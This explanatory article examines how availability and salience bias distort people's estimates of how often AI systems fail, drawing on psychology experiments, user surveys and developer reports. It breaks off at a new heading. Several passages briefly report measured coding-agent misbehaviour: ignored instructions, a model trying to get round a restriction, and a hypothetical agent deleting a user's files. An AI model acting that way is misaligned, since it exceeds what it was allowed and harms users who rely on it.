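# Availability and salience bias in estimates of how often AI systems fail

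## What a failure rate is and how memory distorts it

Availability and salience bias is the tendency to misjudge how often an AI system fails because some failures are easier to notice and remember than others. Users usually remember and retell a chatbot's invention of a court case more readily than a slightly wrong date, and they remember hardly any of the thousands of answers that were fine. Journalists and the people who test and train the systems form impressions of reliability in the same way, so the bias can affect which faults developers choose to fix as well as what the public believes. Psychologists have studied the general bias since the early 1970s, but there are far fewer experiments on AI errors, and much of what people say about the bias in AI evaluation is inferred from the older work.

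### What goes into the number

Judging whether an impression of how often a system fails is wrong requires a true figure to compare it with, and that figure must be carefully defined. IEEE's reference page *Failure Rate* defines the term as failures per unit time for a given population of items under specified conditions. Measuring by time suits a pump better than a chatbot, which is idle between questions. A computing dictionary's entry, *failure rate*, is looser and allows failures of a specified category to be counted per period, per number of runs or per some other unit. For an AI system, the useful definition is the share of uses, under a stated pattern of use, in which the system does something that counts as a failure. The numerator is the number of failures, and the denominator is the total number of uses, messages or users.

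A failure rate depends heavily on its numerator, the number of events counted as failures, as two figures published in 2026 show. *Wink* (2026), a paper on coding agents (AI systems that write and run code over many steps), reports misbehaviour in around 29% of 42,920 trajectories, which are records of agents at work in real user sessions. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied a new model, OpenAI estimated that about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns would break its harassment policy. Both figures describe production traffic, meaning the real conversations and tasks that a deployed system handles. The first rate is more than three thousand times the second, but it doesn't show that the coding agents were three thousand times worse, because *Wink* counts everyday trouble such as ignored instructions and failed tool calls, while OpenAI's figure covers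 one rare kind of forbidden content. A turn is also a smaller unit than a trajectory.

A person, a rule or another model also has to judge which outputs count as failures, and judges differ. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists who rated the chatbot's replies to people in distress agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. Judging errors matter more when failures are rare. OpenAI compares looking for rare events to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If a judge wrongly flags one good output in 1,000, and real failures occur once in 10,000 outputs, the judge raises about ten false alarms for every real failure.

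A failure rate also depends on its denominator. In the same post, OpenAI estimated that possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in the conversations of 0.07% of users active in a given week, but in only 0.01% of messages. For heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the figures are 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. The share of users is higher because a user sends many messages, and one is enough to put that user in the count. These figures measure what users bring to the chatbot, not its failures, but the same arithmetic applies to failures.

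A system's failure rate depends on whether it is measured per message, per conversation or per user. If each use fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in n uses is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A system that fails on 1% of messages will therefore fail at least once in about 10% of ten-message conversations, and about 87% of people who send 200 messages in a month will encounter a failure. In practice failures cluster, since a conversation that has gone wrong tends to stay wrong, so the rates per conversation and per user are lower than independence implies.

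The choice of unit can even change which system looks better. OpenAI's 2025 chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports that 12.7% of claims by the model o3 were incorrect, against 12.9% for GPT-4o. Yet 22.0% of o3's responses contained at least one major incorrect claim, against 20.6% of GPT-4o's. The gaps are small, and the second measure counts only major errors, so the ranking deserves little weight. But o3 also made more correct claims per response (7.7 against 6.8), and a response with more claims has more chances to contain an incorrect one.

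The pattern of use matters at least as much. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, where the company expects error rates to be much higher than in production. The same applies even more to red teaming, the deliberate attempt to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses, where the share of failures depends on how hard and how cleverly the testers tried. Developers also learn about failures from raters, who score or compare AI outputs for evaluation or training. When a rater picks the best of two or more responses, the developer keeps the choice as preference data and can train later models on it, so the rater's impression of what goes wrong may affect those models too.

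A count of failures with no denominator can mislead. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) cites figures of 140 million weekly ChatGPT users in January 2024 and approximately 850 million in December 2025. If the failure rate and the use per person stayed constant, that growth would multiply the number of failures by about six. The paper also estimates that, for one kind of chatbot harm, harm per exposure fell to a little over half its earlier level while exposure tripled. Total harm therefore rose even though each exposure became safer, and anyone who only counted incidents would have seen things getting worse.

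### Judging frequency by what comes to mind

Few users keep a tally of a chatbot's good answers, so when asked how often it gets things wrong, most will think of the times it did. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, called this kind of shortcut the availability heuristic, which means judging how frequent something is by how easily examples come to mind. They saw sense in it, because common things are generally easier to recall than rare ones and people are good at sensing what they could recall. When one group had seven seconds to guess how many members of a category they could list in two minutes, their guesses correlated at 0.93 with the number people actually listed. The heuristic misleads people when something other than frequency makes an example easy to recall.

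Tversky and Kahneman's best-known demonstration used recorded lists of 39 names. Two of the lists had 19 very famous women and 20 less famous men, and the other two had 19 very famous men and 20 less famous women. Subjects who were asked to recall as many names as they could wrote down an average of 12.3 of the famous names and 8.4 of the others. Other subjects judged whether the list held more men or more women, and 80 of the 99 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Because the groups differed by only one name, a slight bias was enough to produce the wrong answer, so the experiment establishes the direction of the error but reveals little about its size. In another of their studies, where people judged how often pairs of words had appeared, Tversky and Kahneman described the judgements as generally accurate, with a slight but highly systematic bias.

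Salience differs from availability, though writers often confuse them. Salience is how strongly an event draws attention when it happens, for example because it is severe or absurd, while availability is how easily examples come to mind later, when someone asks for an estimate. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) list salience and recency among several influences on recall. Seeing a house on fire, for instance, probably affects a person's sense of the risk more than reading about a fire in the local paper. An example can also be available without ever having been salient. In the 1973 paper, 105 of 152 subjects judged that, for most of five consonants, more words start with the letter than have it in third place, when the reverse holds for all five. A word like "kitchen" isn't striking, but it comes to mind easily because people search memory by first letters.

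*Memory and Probability* (Bordalo, Conlon and colleagues, 2022) gives a mathematical account of why people recall some experiences and not others, based on similarity and interference. In the model, a question acts as a cue. The chance of recalling a given experience equals its similarity to the cue, divided by the summed similarity of everything in memory to that cue. The division captures interference, because all experiences compete for retrieval. A person trying to think of deaths by flood may recall accidental drownings instead. The person makes several such attempts for each possibility, discards the irrelevant memories, and takes the share of successful recalls as the probability.

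If the account is right, an event should seem more common when its alternatives are unrelated to each other, even if its true frequency stays the same, because unrelated alternatives are hard to recall as a single category. Bordalo and colleagues tested this with two groups of about 240 students each. The students saw 40 words one by one, then estimated the chance that a word drawn at random would be an animal. The true share was 40% in both groups. The average estimate was one percentage point too high when the other words were all men's and women's names, and 12.7 points too high when the other words had nothing in common.

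AI failures may well fit this pattern. Invented references resemble one another, while a general-purpose chatbot's successes are as varied as recipes, code and letters to landlords. People asked how often a chatbot makes up references should therefore overestimate. This is an extrapolation, since the students were judging word lists. The model also implies that people neglect rare events that nobody asks them about, which is relevant to failures that users seldom see or do not notice.

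### The share of failures among remembered cases

A much simpler model is enough to show how large the distortion could get. Suppose that failures occur at rate p, and that a person recalls each failure with probability a and each success with probability b. Among everything the person recalls, the share of failures is

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Suppose the failure rate p is 1%, and a person remembers a failure with probability a = 50% and a success with probability b = 5%. In 1,000 uses there are 10 failures and 990 successes. The person recalls, on average, 5 of the failures and 49.5 of the successes, so failures make up 5 of 54.5 remembered cases, or about 9%. A system that fails once in 100 uses therefore seems to fail about once in 11. The values of a and b are illustrative and not based on measurements.

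The odds of failure among remembered cases are the true odds multiplied by a/b, which is 10 in this example. When a/b is 1, the remembered share of failures equals p, even if many cases are forgotten. When failures are rare, the remembered share is nearly a/b times p. The names experiment allows a rough check with real values. Subjects recalled about 65% of the famous names and 42% of the others, so famous names made up 59% of the names they recalled, compared with 49% of the list.

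People may not report the share they remember. In the experiment with animals and first names, animals were 54% of the words that subjects correctly recalled, but the average estimate was about 41%, which was almost exactly right. Part of that gap may come from the recall task, which asked for up to 15 animals and up to 15 other words and so pushed the two counts closer together. Even so, the 9% describes what a user remembers, and the user may partly correct for that, so it would be rash to treat it as a forecast of the user's estimate.

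The ratio a/b can change as a system improves. Suppose a developer halves the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, mostly by removing dull errors, and the remaining failures are twice as memorable, so a/b rises from 10 to 20. The remembered share is still about 9%, so users would not notice that the failure rate had halved.

Selective sharing can distort estimates of failure rates even when people's memories are accurate. Suppose users post one in 50 failures and one in 10,000 successes online. If a system fails 1% of the time, about two thirds of the posts will show failures, all of them genuine. A reader who remembered every post perfectly would still be badly misinformed about the failure rate. *Availability*, an essay on the heuristic from Read the Sequences, raises the possibility of a similar effect in a 1978 study. Participants thought homicide caused more deaths than suicide, though suicide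 caused twice as many, and the essay suggests that people may talk more about murders. Bordalo and colleagues likewise note that news coverage may fill memory with more plane crashes than cases of diabetes, though they leave that extension of their model to later work.

The formula also assumes that the person has seen at least one failure. If p is 1%, someone who has used a system 50 times has about a 61% chance of having seen none, and the remembered share is then zero however vivid a failure would have been. Formal tests can miss failures in the same way. At a failure rate of 1%, 100 independent trials still have a 37% chance of producing none. In its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says that tests in which the model never tried to get round a restriction do not establish reliability in other settings. That problem goes beyond sample size, because other settings involve a different pattern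 of use.

### How often and how bad

It is still reasonable to care more about some failures than others. Suppose a coding agent leaves a clumsy comment in 2% of tasks and deletes a user's files in 0.01%. Deletions are 200 times rarer, but if each does a thousand times the damage of a clumsy comment, their expected damage per task is five times as high, and a developer would be right to fix them first. The developer would be wrong to conclude from one memorable deletion that the agent often deletes files.

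Frequency and severity are hard to keep apart in practice, because severe failures are easier to remember. Tversky and Kahneman remarked in 1973 that people dwell on extreme outcomes such as plane crashes, which may make those outcomes seem likelier than they are. Someone who multiplies that inflated likelihood by the size of the harm counts severity twice. The remedy is to estimate frequency and severity separately before combining them. OpenAI did something close to this for Astra when it simulated the model's use on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and graded the misbehaviour it flagged by severity. Astra had about 53% fewer flags than its predecessor in the more serious grades, and OpenAI also reported that such behaviour was very rare overall.

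## How people judge an AI's accuracy after watching it fail

If memory exaggerates how often AI systems fail, people who watch a system make a known number of mistakes should later report too many, and the most striking mistakes should distort their reports most. Four recent papers come close to testing this. Their participants saw a short series of outputs that included errors, and the researchers varied the kind of error but not the number. In most of the experiments, the kind of error changed what participants thought of the system. Memory is only one possible reason. An obvious error is also easier to notice, may reveal more about the system's ability, and may do more harm, and any of these could lower someone's opinion of the system even if they remembered every output perfectly.

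The papers also measured different things. One measured perceived accuracy, a person's estimate of the share of a system's outputs that were correct. The others measured predictions of future performance, trust ratings or bids of real money. A person can trust a system less without believing that it fails more often, so a drop in trust is weaker evidence than a wrong estimate that the person has misjudged the failure rate.

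### Noticing an error

The most direct test comes from Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023), in *How Accurate Does It Feel?* They asked 54 crowd workers to guess whether single sentences written by shoppers described a laptop or a jacket. Every worker got the easy sentences right, such as "it needs to have lots of pockets and a hood too". On difficult sentences, 70% to 80% of the workers were right. On impossible ones, such as "I am going to buy a new cheap one", they did about as well as chance.

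The main experiment had 225 participants in five equal groups. Each participant read 30 sentences labelled "laptop" or "jacket" by a fictional classifier (a system that sorts items into categories) and said whether each label was correct. Three groups saw the same 10 easy, 10 difficult and 10 impossible sentences, with eight wrong labels, so the classifier was 73% accurate for all three. The wrong labels were all on easy sentences for one group, difficult sentences for another and impossible sentences for the third. Participants never learned the right answers. At the end, they estimated how many of the 30 labels had been correct.

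The average estimate of the classifier's accuracy was 66% when the errors fell on easy sentences, 73% when they fell on difficult ones and 78% when they fell on impossible ones. Of the other two groups, which saw no errors, the one shown 30 easy sentences estimated 95% and the one shown a mixed list estimated 82%.

These results may have arisen because participants never noticed many of the errors. When the errors fell on impossible sentences, participants accepted 67% of the labels on those sentences, though only 20% were correct. Some explained that they went along with the label when in doubt. People are unlikely to recall an error as an error if they accepted it at the time. The results also look like the availability heuristic, since obvious mistakes should come to mind more easily. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest this as a possible explanation but did not test it, and their data favour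 the simpler explanation that many errors went unnoticed.

Because participants judged every label as they went, the share they accepted can be set beside the share they later believed had been correct.

| Where the errors fell | True accuracy | Labels accepted | Accuracy estimated afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight on easy sentences | 73% | 64% | 66% |
| Eight on difficult sentences | 73% | 79% | 73% |
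| Eight on impossible sentences | 73% | 86% | 78% |
| No errors, mixed sentences | 100% | 89% | 82% |
| No errors, easy sentences | 100% | 99% | 95% |

The estimate of accuracy was higher than the acceptance rate only when the errors were obvious, which is where availability would have pushed it furthest below. Participants who saw errors on easy sentences rejected about 10.8 labels on average and later reported about 10.2 wrong ones. Their estimate was below the true 73% because they had rejected about three correct labels as well as nearly all of the eight wrong ones.

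Participants who saw errors on impossible sentences rejected only about four labels, but later reported between six and seven wrong ones. A similar gap appeared for the flawless classifiers. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that people may have accepted some of the flawless classifiers' labels while unsure, and that this doubt may have lowered their later estimates of accuracy. Two attention checks may also have raised the number of errors reported, because they looked like ordinary items and told participants to answer "no".

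The comparison is limited because it uses group averages, and because judging each label may have helped participants keep a tally, which few ordinary users do. Papenmeier and colleagues also did not tell participants who or what had produced the labels, so participants may not have been thinking of an AI. Even so, there is no sign in the data that obvious errors came to seem more common in memory during the experiment, which took about 12 minutes.

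### What a mistake suggests about ability

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, offer an explanation that doesn't depend on faulty memory. In their model, people assume a system has a single level of ability within a subject such as mathematics. The chance of success rises with ability and falls with task difficulty. Able people rarely fail easy tasks, so failing an easy task is much stronger evidence of low ability than failing a hard one. Examiners rely on the same logic when they score standardised tests.

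Dreyfuss and Raux then add an assumption about AI, which is that people judge how hard a task is for an AI partly by how hard it is for humans:

perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × true difficulty for the AI

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. At 0, people know exactly which tasks are hard for the AI, and at 1, they assume that the same tasks are hard for the AI as for humans. Dreyfuss and Raux call this tendency human projection.

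Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong system solves 96% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones, while a weak system solves 80% and 20%. A weak system is five times as likely as a strong one to fail an easy task (20% against 4%), so one such failure lowers the probability that the system is strong from 50% to 17%. A weak system is only twice as likely to fail a hard task (80% against 40%), so one hard failure lowers the probability only to 33%. This reasoning is sound if the system fails more often on tasks that people find harder, but it misleads people about a system that fails easy and hard tasks equally often.

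To test their model of how people judge AI, Dreyfuss and Raux needed an AI whose success on a problem was unrelated to how many people got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 met this condition on 414 multiple-choice problems from an international mathematics test for schools, and it solved 82% of them. ChatGPT 3.5 is now long out of date, but the experiment is about what people believed about it.

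The 911 participants who predicted ChatGPT's answers gave it an 80% chance of success on average, which was almost exactly right. But they misjudged which problems it would fail, giving it about a 90% chance on the easiest and 65% on the hardest. Another 222 participants predicted the answers of a randomly chosen person, and their estimates fell about twice as steeply with difficulty.

About 800 participants predicted whether ChatGPT would solve a hard problem, learned how it had done on a different problem, and then predicted again. A failure lowered their predictions more if the failed problem was easy for humans. This effect was modest, with the fitted slope implying a difference of about five percentage points between the easy and hard failures in the experiment. Difficulty mattered more for successes, with the same calculation implying predictions about 13 points higher after a hard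 success than after an easy one. Participants saw only one result, just before revising their prediction, so the experiment did not test how accurately people remember a series of failures.

Dreyfuss and Raux also studied Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey matches each question to a library of answers that staff have checked, so a typical mistake is a good answer to some other question. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where in the car to install it and advice on the best brand of baby food are both useless, but a person might have misread the question the first way, and the second mistake is much stranger. They chose five pairs of real conversations in which parents had rated the two answers equally useless but one misunderstanding far more reasonable than the other.

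The 905 participants, all current or expecting parents, each saw three useful answers followed by two useless ones. About half saw reasonable mistakes and the others saw unreasonable ones. After each conversation, they estimated the chance that the chatbot would answer a random parenting question correctly. Unreasonable mistakes lowered these estimates 80% more than reasonable ones did, and lowered trust 75% more.

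The kind of mistakes people saw also affected their behaviour. When offered a choice between links to the chatbot and a list of parenting articles, 39% of those who had seen unreasonable mistakes chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second used it. That is about six people compared with 15, so the difference in use is much less certain than the difference in beliefs.

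Both groups had seen two failures in five conversations and gave their estimates immediately, so forgetting is unlikely to explain the gap between their estimates. A strange answer may still have drawn more attention than a reasonable one, and the experiment cannot separate that effect from an inference about ability. Dewey was highly accurate overall, so its strange mistakes did mislead people. But Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call projection a bias, arguing that someone who knows little about how an AI works may reasonably start from what they know about humans.

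In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) expected to find the same pattern in a different task but mostly did not. Their 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams from written prompts. The tool failed one, three or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then wrote their own prompts for new diagrams and could earn 50 cents each time the tool succeeded. They had to bid to use the tool. A computer drew a random price, and participants paid that price if their bid was at least as high, so it made sense to bid what they thought the chance was worth.

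More errors lowered the average bid, from 27 cents after one to 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids averaged 23 cents when the errors fell on easy diagrams and 25 cents when they fell on hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a difference of two or three cents, about as much as two additional errors lowered the bids.

Before bidding, participants saw a summary of the tool's results, including the percentage of errors. They may not have needed to recall the failures, so it may not have mattered that some were easier to recall than others. Anthis and colleagues did not test this by comparing these participants with others who saw no summary.

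People could still draw conclusions about ability after seeing the summary, but the design may have hidden that effect too. All participants saw attempts at the same ten diagrams, so those who saw failures on easy diagrams also saw successes on hard ones. In the invented example above, a system that solves only one of the two tasks has a 37.5% probability of being able, whether it solves the easy one or the hard one. The simplest formula for scoring tests also bases its estimate of ability only on the total score. The people whom Dreyfuss and Raux describe could therefore have bid the same amount in both groups. The parenting experiment avoided this problem because both groups saw the same successes.

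Bids are also a rough guide to beliefs about accuracy. If participants had expected to succeed as often as the demonstrations did, and cared only about their average winnings, they would have bid 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five. Actual bids started much lower and fell by only six cents. Participants may have doubted their own prompts or disliked the gamble.

Easy errors did lower participants' expectations of AI's usefulness more than hard ones, as measured by a questionnaire (p = 0.036, one-sided). The questions were about AI in general, such as whether it makes the participant more productive, so they also didn't measure how often participants thought the tool would fail. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never follow news or stories about AI bid less after five easy errors than after five hard ones. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people with weaker expectations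 of AI may react more to unhumanlike errors, but they would need to replicate the result in a new sample.

### Severe and recent errors

Some errors lower trust because of the damage they could do. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, asked 364 people to play either a military operator looking for threats or a social media moderator protecting teenagers. Each person saw 14 images with an AI's classification, said whether they agreed, and then learned the correct answer. In most groups the AI made one mistake, always flagging something harmless. The mistake was either minor or severe, as judged by 117 people in an earlier study, and came first, last or at a random point. Other groups saw no mistakes.

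Participants then answered 12 questions about trust on a scale from 1 to 5. Average trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe mistake came last. It was 2.98 when a severe mistake came first and 3.05 when it came at a random point. The AI was right 13 times out of 14 (93%) for every participant who saw an error, so differences in its accuracy cannot explain these results.

Misremembering how often the AI failed is also a poor explanation. The AI made only one mistake, and some participants clearly remembered that. One wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." Another called the AI "accurate overall" but refused to trust it because its mistakes were "serious and unacceptable". The trust questions also covered whether using the AI was risky and whether it could have negative consequences. Someone who thinks a mistake could kill people should answer yes to both, even if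 they believe such mistakes are rare.

The results on timing are harder to interpret. A minor mistake at the end did not lower trust, which averaged 3.30 when the mistake came last, 3.24 when it came first and 3.26 when there was no mistake. Trust should have fallen if recent errors weigh more simply because they come to mind easily. A severe mistake may harm trust more when it comes last because no correct answers follow it. One participant who saw a mistake on the first image described going from thinking the AI was bad to finding it "surprisingly really good" as the correct answers accumulated.

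The experiment had 16 groups of about 23 people, so chance differences could be sizeable. Two sets of participants who saw no mistakes still differed by 0.14 in average trust (3.40 and 3.26). Trust fell by much more than that after a severe final mistake, but the drop was statistically significant only in the military role. When Freel and colleagues left out the groups that saw no mistakes, the evidence that severity and timing reinforce each other weakened (p = 0.08).

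### Where memory could still matter

These experiments gave availability little chance to affect people's estimates. Participants saw between one and 60 results and answered within minutes. Freel and colleagues revealed the right answer after every image, Anthis and colleagues told participants the percentage of errors, and Dreyfuss and Raux asked for estimates immediately after each parenting conversation. Papenmeier and colleagues did ask people to look back over a whole series, but the obvious errors did not lead them to remember extra ones.

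People who use a chatbot at work may see hundreds of answers over several months and form an opinion only when a colleague asks. The gap between how well they remember failures and successes could be far wider than it is after 30 sentences.

An experiment could test this by showing people 200 outputs over several weeks and marking the same ten as wrong for everyone. Half of the participants would see absurd errors in those ten, and the rest would see dull errors that were equally harmful and equally hard to avoid. If the people who saw absurd errors later reported more failures, even though both groups had noticed all ten at the time, availability would be the most likely explanation. None of the four papers includes this comparison.

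### Algorithm aversion and later findings

Much of the interest in how people react to AI errors goes back to *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), a study of people choosing between a human forecaster and a statistical algorithm. People became less willing to use the algorithm after watching it perform, even when they had seen it do better than the human. They lost confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human who made the same mistake.

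That is evidence of a double standard, but people may not have misjudged the failure rate. A person might know exactly how often the algorithm had been wrong and still expect the human to improve, or hold the algorithm to a higher standard. Choices and confidence ratings alone cannot show which of these happened.

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) complain that others cited the 2015 paper as evidence about how often people use algorithms in general, when it was about the effect of seeing an algorithm err. Their own conclusion was that people "prefer algorithmic to human judgment". The aversion is also easier to overcome than the original result might suggest. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly.

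Two large reviews from 2025 suggest that whether people prefer AI or avoid it depends on the task. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 participants and found a small average aversion to AI among consumers, of about a fifth of a standard deviation. They argue that this aversion varies strongly with context, is changing rapidly and is often a product of how researchers study it. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) reviews comparisons of people's preferences for AI and for humans, and according to MIT Sloan it covers more than 160 studies and over 80,000 participants. People tended to prefer AI when they thought it was more capable than humans and the task did not call for personal treatment, as in forecasting a product's sales. Both reviews cover preferences in general, so they provide little evidence about how people count the errors they have seen.

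Watching an AI fail does not always make people too cautious. In another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, 117 participants assigned 60 mathematics problems, one at a time, to either an AI or a human, and saw after each problem whether their choice had solved it. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. Participants then decided who should attempt ten more problems of each kind. The best plan was to give the easy problems to humans and the hard ones to the AI.

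Dreyfuss and Raux presented the AI to about half of the participants as a humanlike assistant called Morgan, and to the others as a "black box". Participants were more likely to give the AI every problem when it was Morgan (34%) than when it was a black box (15%), and less likely to choose the best plan (55% against 73%). Those who gave Morgan every problem had seen, or could have seen, it fail a third of the easy ones. Dreyfuss and Raux attribute the choice to projection, in which people apply human standards to the AI and so expect a system that beats humans at hard problems to beat them at easy ones too.

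The mistake had a fairly small effect, since the best plan would solve 14.4 of the 20 problems on average, compared with 13.2 for the AI alone and 10.1 for humans alone. The black-box description also made participants less optimistic about the AI initially, but the difference in full adoption remained after Dreyfuss and Raux accounted for that. In an earlier sample of 309 people, the black-box description again reduced full adoption but did not lead more people to the best plan. Dreyfuss and Raux attribute this to participants misjudging which problems humans found hard, and for the later sample they labelled the two sets as grade-school and high-school problems.

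Their theoretical analysis also describes how excessive caution could last. People who keep using an AI keep seeing how it performs, which gives them some chance to correct a wrong opinion. But if someone stops using it because of a bad early mistake, they see no further results, so their low opinion can persist indefinitely, even if the AI would have outperformed the human they chose instead.

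## Why people underestimate failures they rarely see or do not notice

Someone who has never noticed a chatbot fail has no failures to remember, so the availability heuristic should make them think failures are rarer than they are. They may not have used the chatbot enough to see a rare failure, or they may have seen failures and mistaken them for good answers. More use eventually corrects an impression based on too few cases, but it doesn't help someone who keeps mistaking bad answers for good ones.

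### Learning the odds from experience

Psychologists first studied the effect of rarity with gambles. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues asked 100 students to choose between pairs of gambles. One pair offered either 3 points for certain or an 80% chance of 4 points. Half read the odds. The others saw two buttons, and each press drew one outcome from the gamble behind that button. They could press as often as they liked before choosing which gamble to play for money.

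Of the students who learned the odds by pressing buttons, 88% took the risky gamble, compared with only 36% of those who read the odds. The rare event in that gamble was winning nothing, and the button-pressers acted as if it hardly mattered. The pattern reversed when the rare event was a large prize. Given a choice between a 2.5% chance of 32 points and a 25% chance of 3 points, 64% of the readers chose the 32-point gamble, but only 12% of the button-pressers did. Across six such problems, the groups differed by 36 percentage points on average, although each problem had only 25 students per group.

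This difference is called the description–experience gap. People tend to give rare events too much weight, or influence on their choices, when told the odds, and too little when they learn from their own trials. Someone can know the odds exactly and still give a rare event too much weight, so the gap alone doesn't show that anyone's estimate is wrong.

Hertwig and colleagues proposed that people neglect rare events because they draw small samples and give more weight to recent outcomes. Students stopped after a median of 15 presses, about seven per button, and 78% of them saw the rare event less often than its true odds implied. The second half of a student's presses predicted 75% of final choices, while the first half predicted only 59%. A rare event is unlikely to be among the latest outcomes, so people who rely on those are likely to neglect it even after seeing many outcomes.

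Researchers have since disputed how much of the gap remains once sampling error is removed. *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap* (Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer, 2022) recounts that Fox and Hadar reanalysed the 2004 data using the frequencies students had actually seen. The choices then fitted the usual overweighting of rare events reasonably well. Other experiments made sure people saw each outcome exactly as often as the odds implied, and some still found a gap, though typically a smaller one. A few studies have found the reverse gap.

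Cubitt and colleagues tested, in one experiment, four possible causes of the gap between choices based on described odds and choices based on sampling: unrepresentative samples, attitudes to unknown odds, the way people receive the odds, and memory. In one version, participants saw every card in a deck exactly once, which gave them the same information as a written description. Only unrepresentative samples produced a significant gap by themselves. A statistical model of the choices suggested that a smaller gap might remain with representative samples, and that people generally overweight rare events even when they learn about them by sampling.

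Many users who underestimate how often AI fails may be reasoning sensibly from a small sample that happened to include few or no failures. If so, seeing more results would correct their estimates. Users who have seen a failure may give it too much weight.

### Twenty uses of a system that fails once in 100

Suppose 1,000 people each use an AI system 20 times, and each use has an independent 1% chance of failure. By the (1 − p)^n formula, about 818 of them (82%) see no failure. About 165 see one, and 17 see two or more.

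If all 1,000 users estimate the failure rate from their own experience alone, 818 put it at zero, 165 at 5%, and 17 at 10% or more. The average estimate matches the true rate of 1%, but every individual estimate is wrong. A survey that published only the average would make users look well informed, even though most think the system never fails and the rest think it fails at least five times as often as it does.

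A run of 20 good answers does not show that a system never fails, and few people would conclude that it does. At the usual 95% confidence level, such a run is compatible with failure rates of up to about 14%. Giving more weight to recent uses would lead most users to underestimate failures, as small samples do, since only about 5% of users would have met a failure in their last five uses.

Chatbot users report widely different experiences with errors. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users in May 2025 about the previous 30 days. Of these users, 19% said they had never received a false or inaccurate response, 27% said rarely, 34% sometimes, and 19% quite often or very often. Luck is one possible explanation, but these people also used different systems for different tasks and had different chances of spotting an error.

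Some users know they may have missed failures. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of participants said they had encountered hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), 18% said they had not, and 14% were unsure. One of them wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected".

People may also hear about more AI failures than they experience. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 Americans, in which 70% thought generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, 53% said they had received inaccurate responses at least sometimes. The comparison is rough because the questions differed and only one survey was limited to regular users.

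### Errors that pass for good answers

If users notice only half of a system's failures, a true failure rate of 1% will look like 0.5% however long they use it. Warren and colleagues tested how well people notice errors by showing 5,151 American adults a screenshot of one chatbot answer each. The answer was either right or wrong and concerned a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The wrong plant advice was to water a snake plant every day and keep it in direct sunlight. The wrong physics answer multiplied force by mass instead of dividing.

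Participants had to look at the screenshot for at least 30 seconds. They then rated the accuracy of wrong answers at 3.63 out of 5 on average and right ones at 3.78. Before they learned which answers were right, their trust in the two kinds differed by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Afterwards it differed by almost two standard deviations. They clearly cared about accuracy but had mostly been unable to judge it. People might check answers to their own questions more carefully, though many ask a chatbot because they don't know the answer.

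A false date reads as smoothly as a true one, so readers usually need outside knowledge to spot it. People interviewed for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) said they could generally tell when ChatGPT was wrong, especially if they knew the subject. But they could not count errors they hadn't noticed, so their confidence is weak evidence that they missed few.

Wrong answers can even be more convincing than right ones, and users have no reason to check an error that matches a common misconception. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants who saw answers without explanations or sources agreed with 78% of the wrong ones and 67% of the right ones. The researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, and they doubt that the result generalises. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*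 (2025), participants were also more confident, and took about eight seconds less per question, when the chatbot was wrong.

Users who accept an AI's output when it is wrong, which is known as overreliance, also remember the error as a success. Conversation logs suggest that users let many failures pass without comment. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had an AI model label 100,000 English conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. The model found some kind of failure in 63% of them, and in 79% of those the user gave no overt sign of a problem.

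That 79% is a poor measure of how often users miss failures. In most of the conversations, the user sent only one message and so could not complain in a later one. Among longer conversations, the figure was 50%. In the most common type of silent failure, the user left abruptly, and some of those users probably left because they had noticed the failure. Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the old prompts to newer models, which failed less than 10% of the time, compared with 42% for the original models. Most of the remaining failures were again silent, but no user saw the new answers, so this result doesn't show whether users would have noticed the failures.

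### Answers that agree with the user

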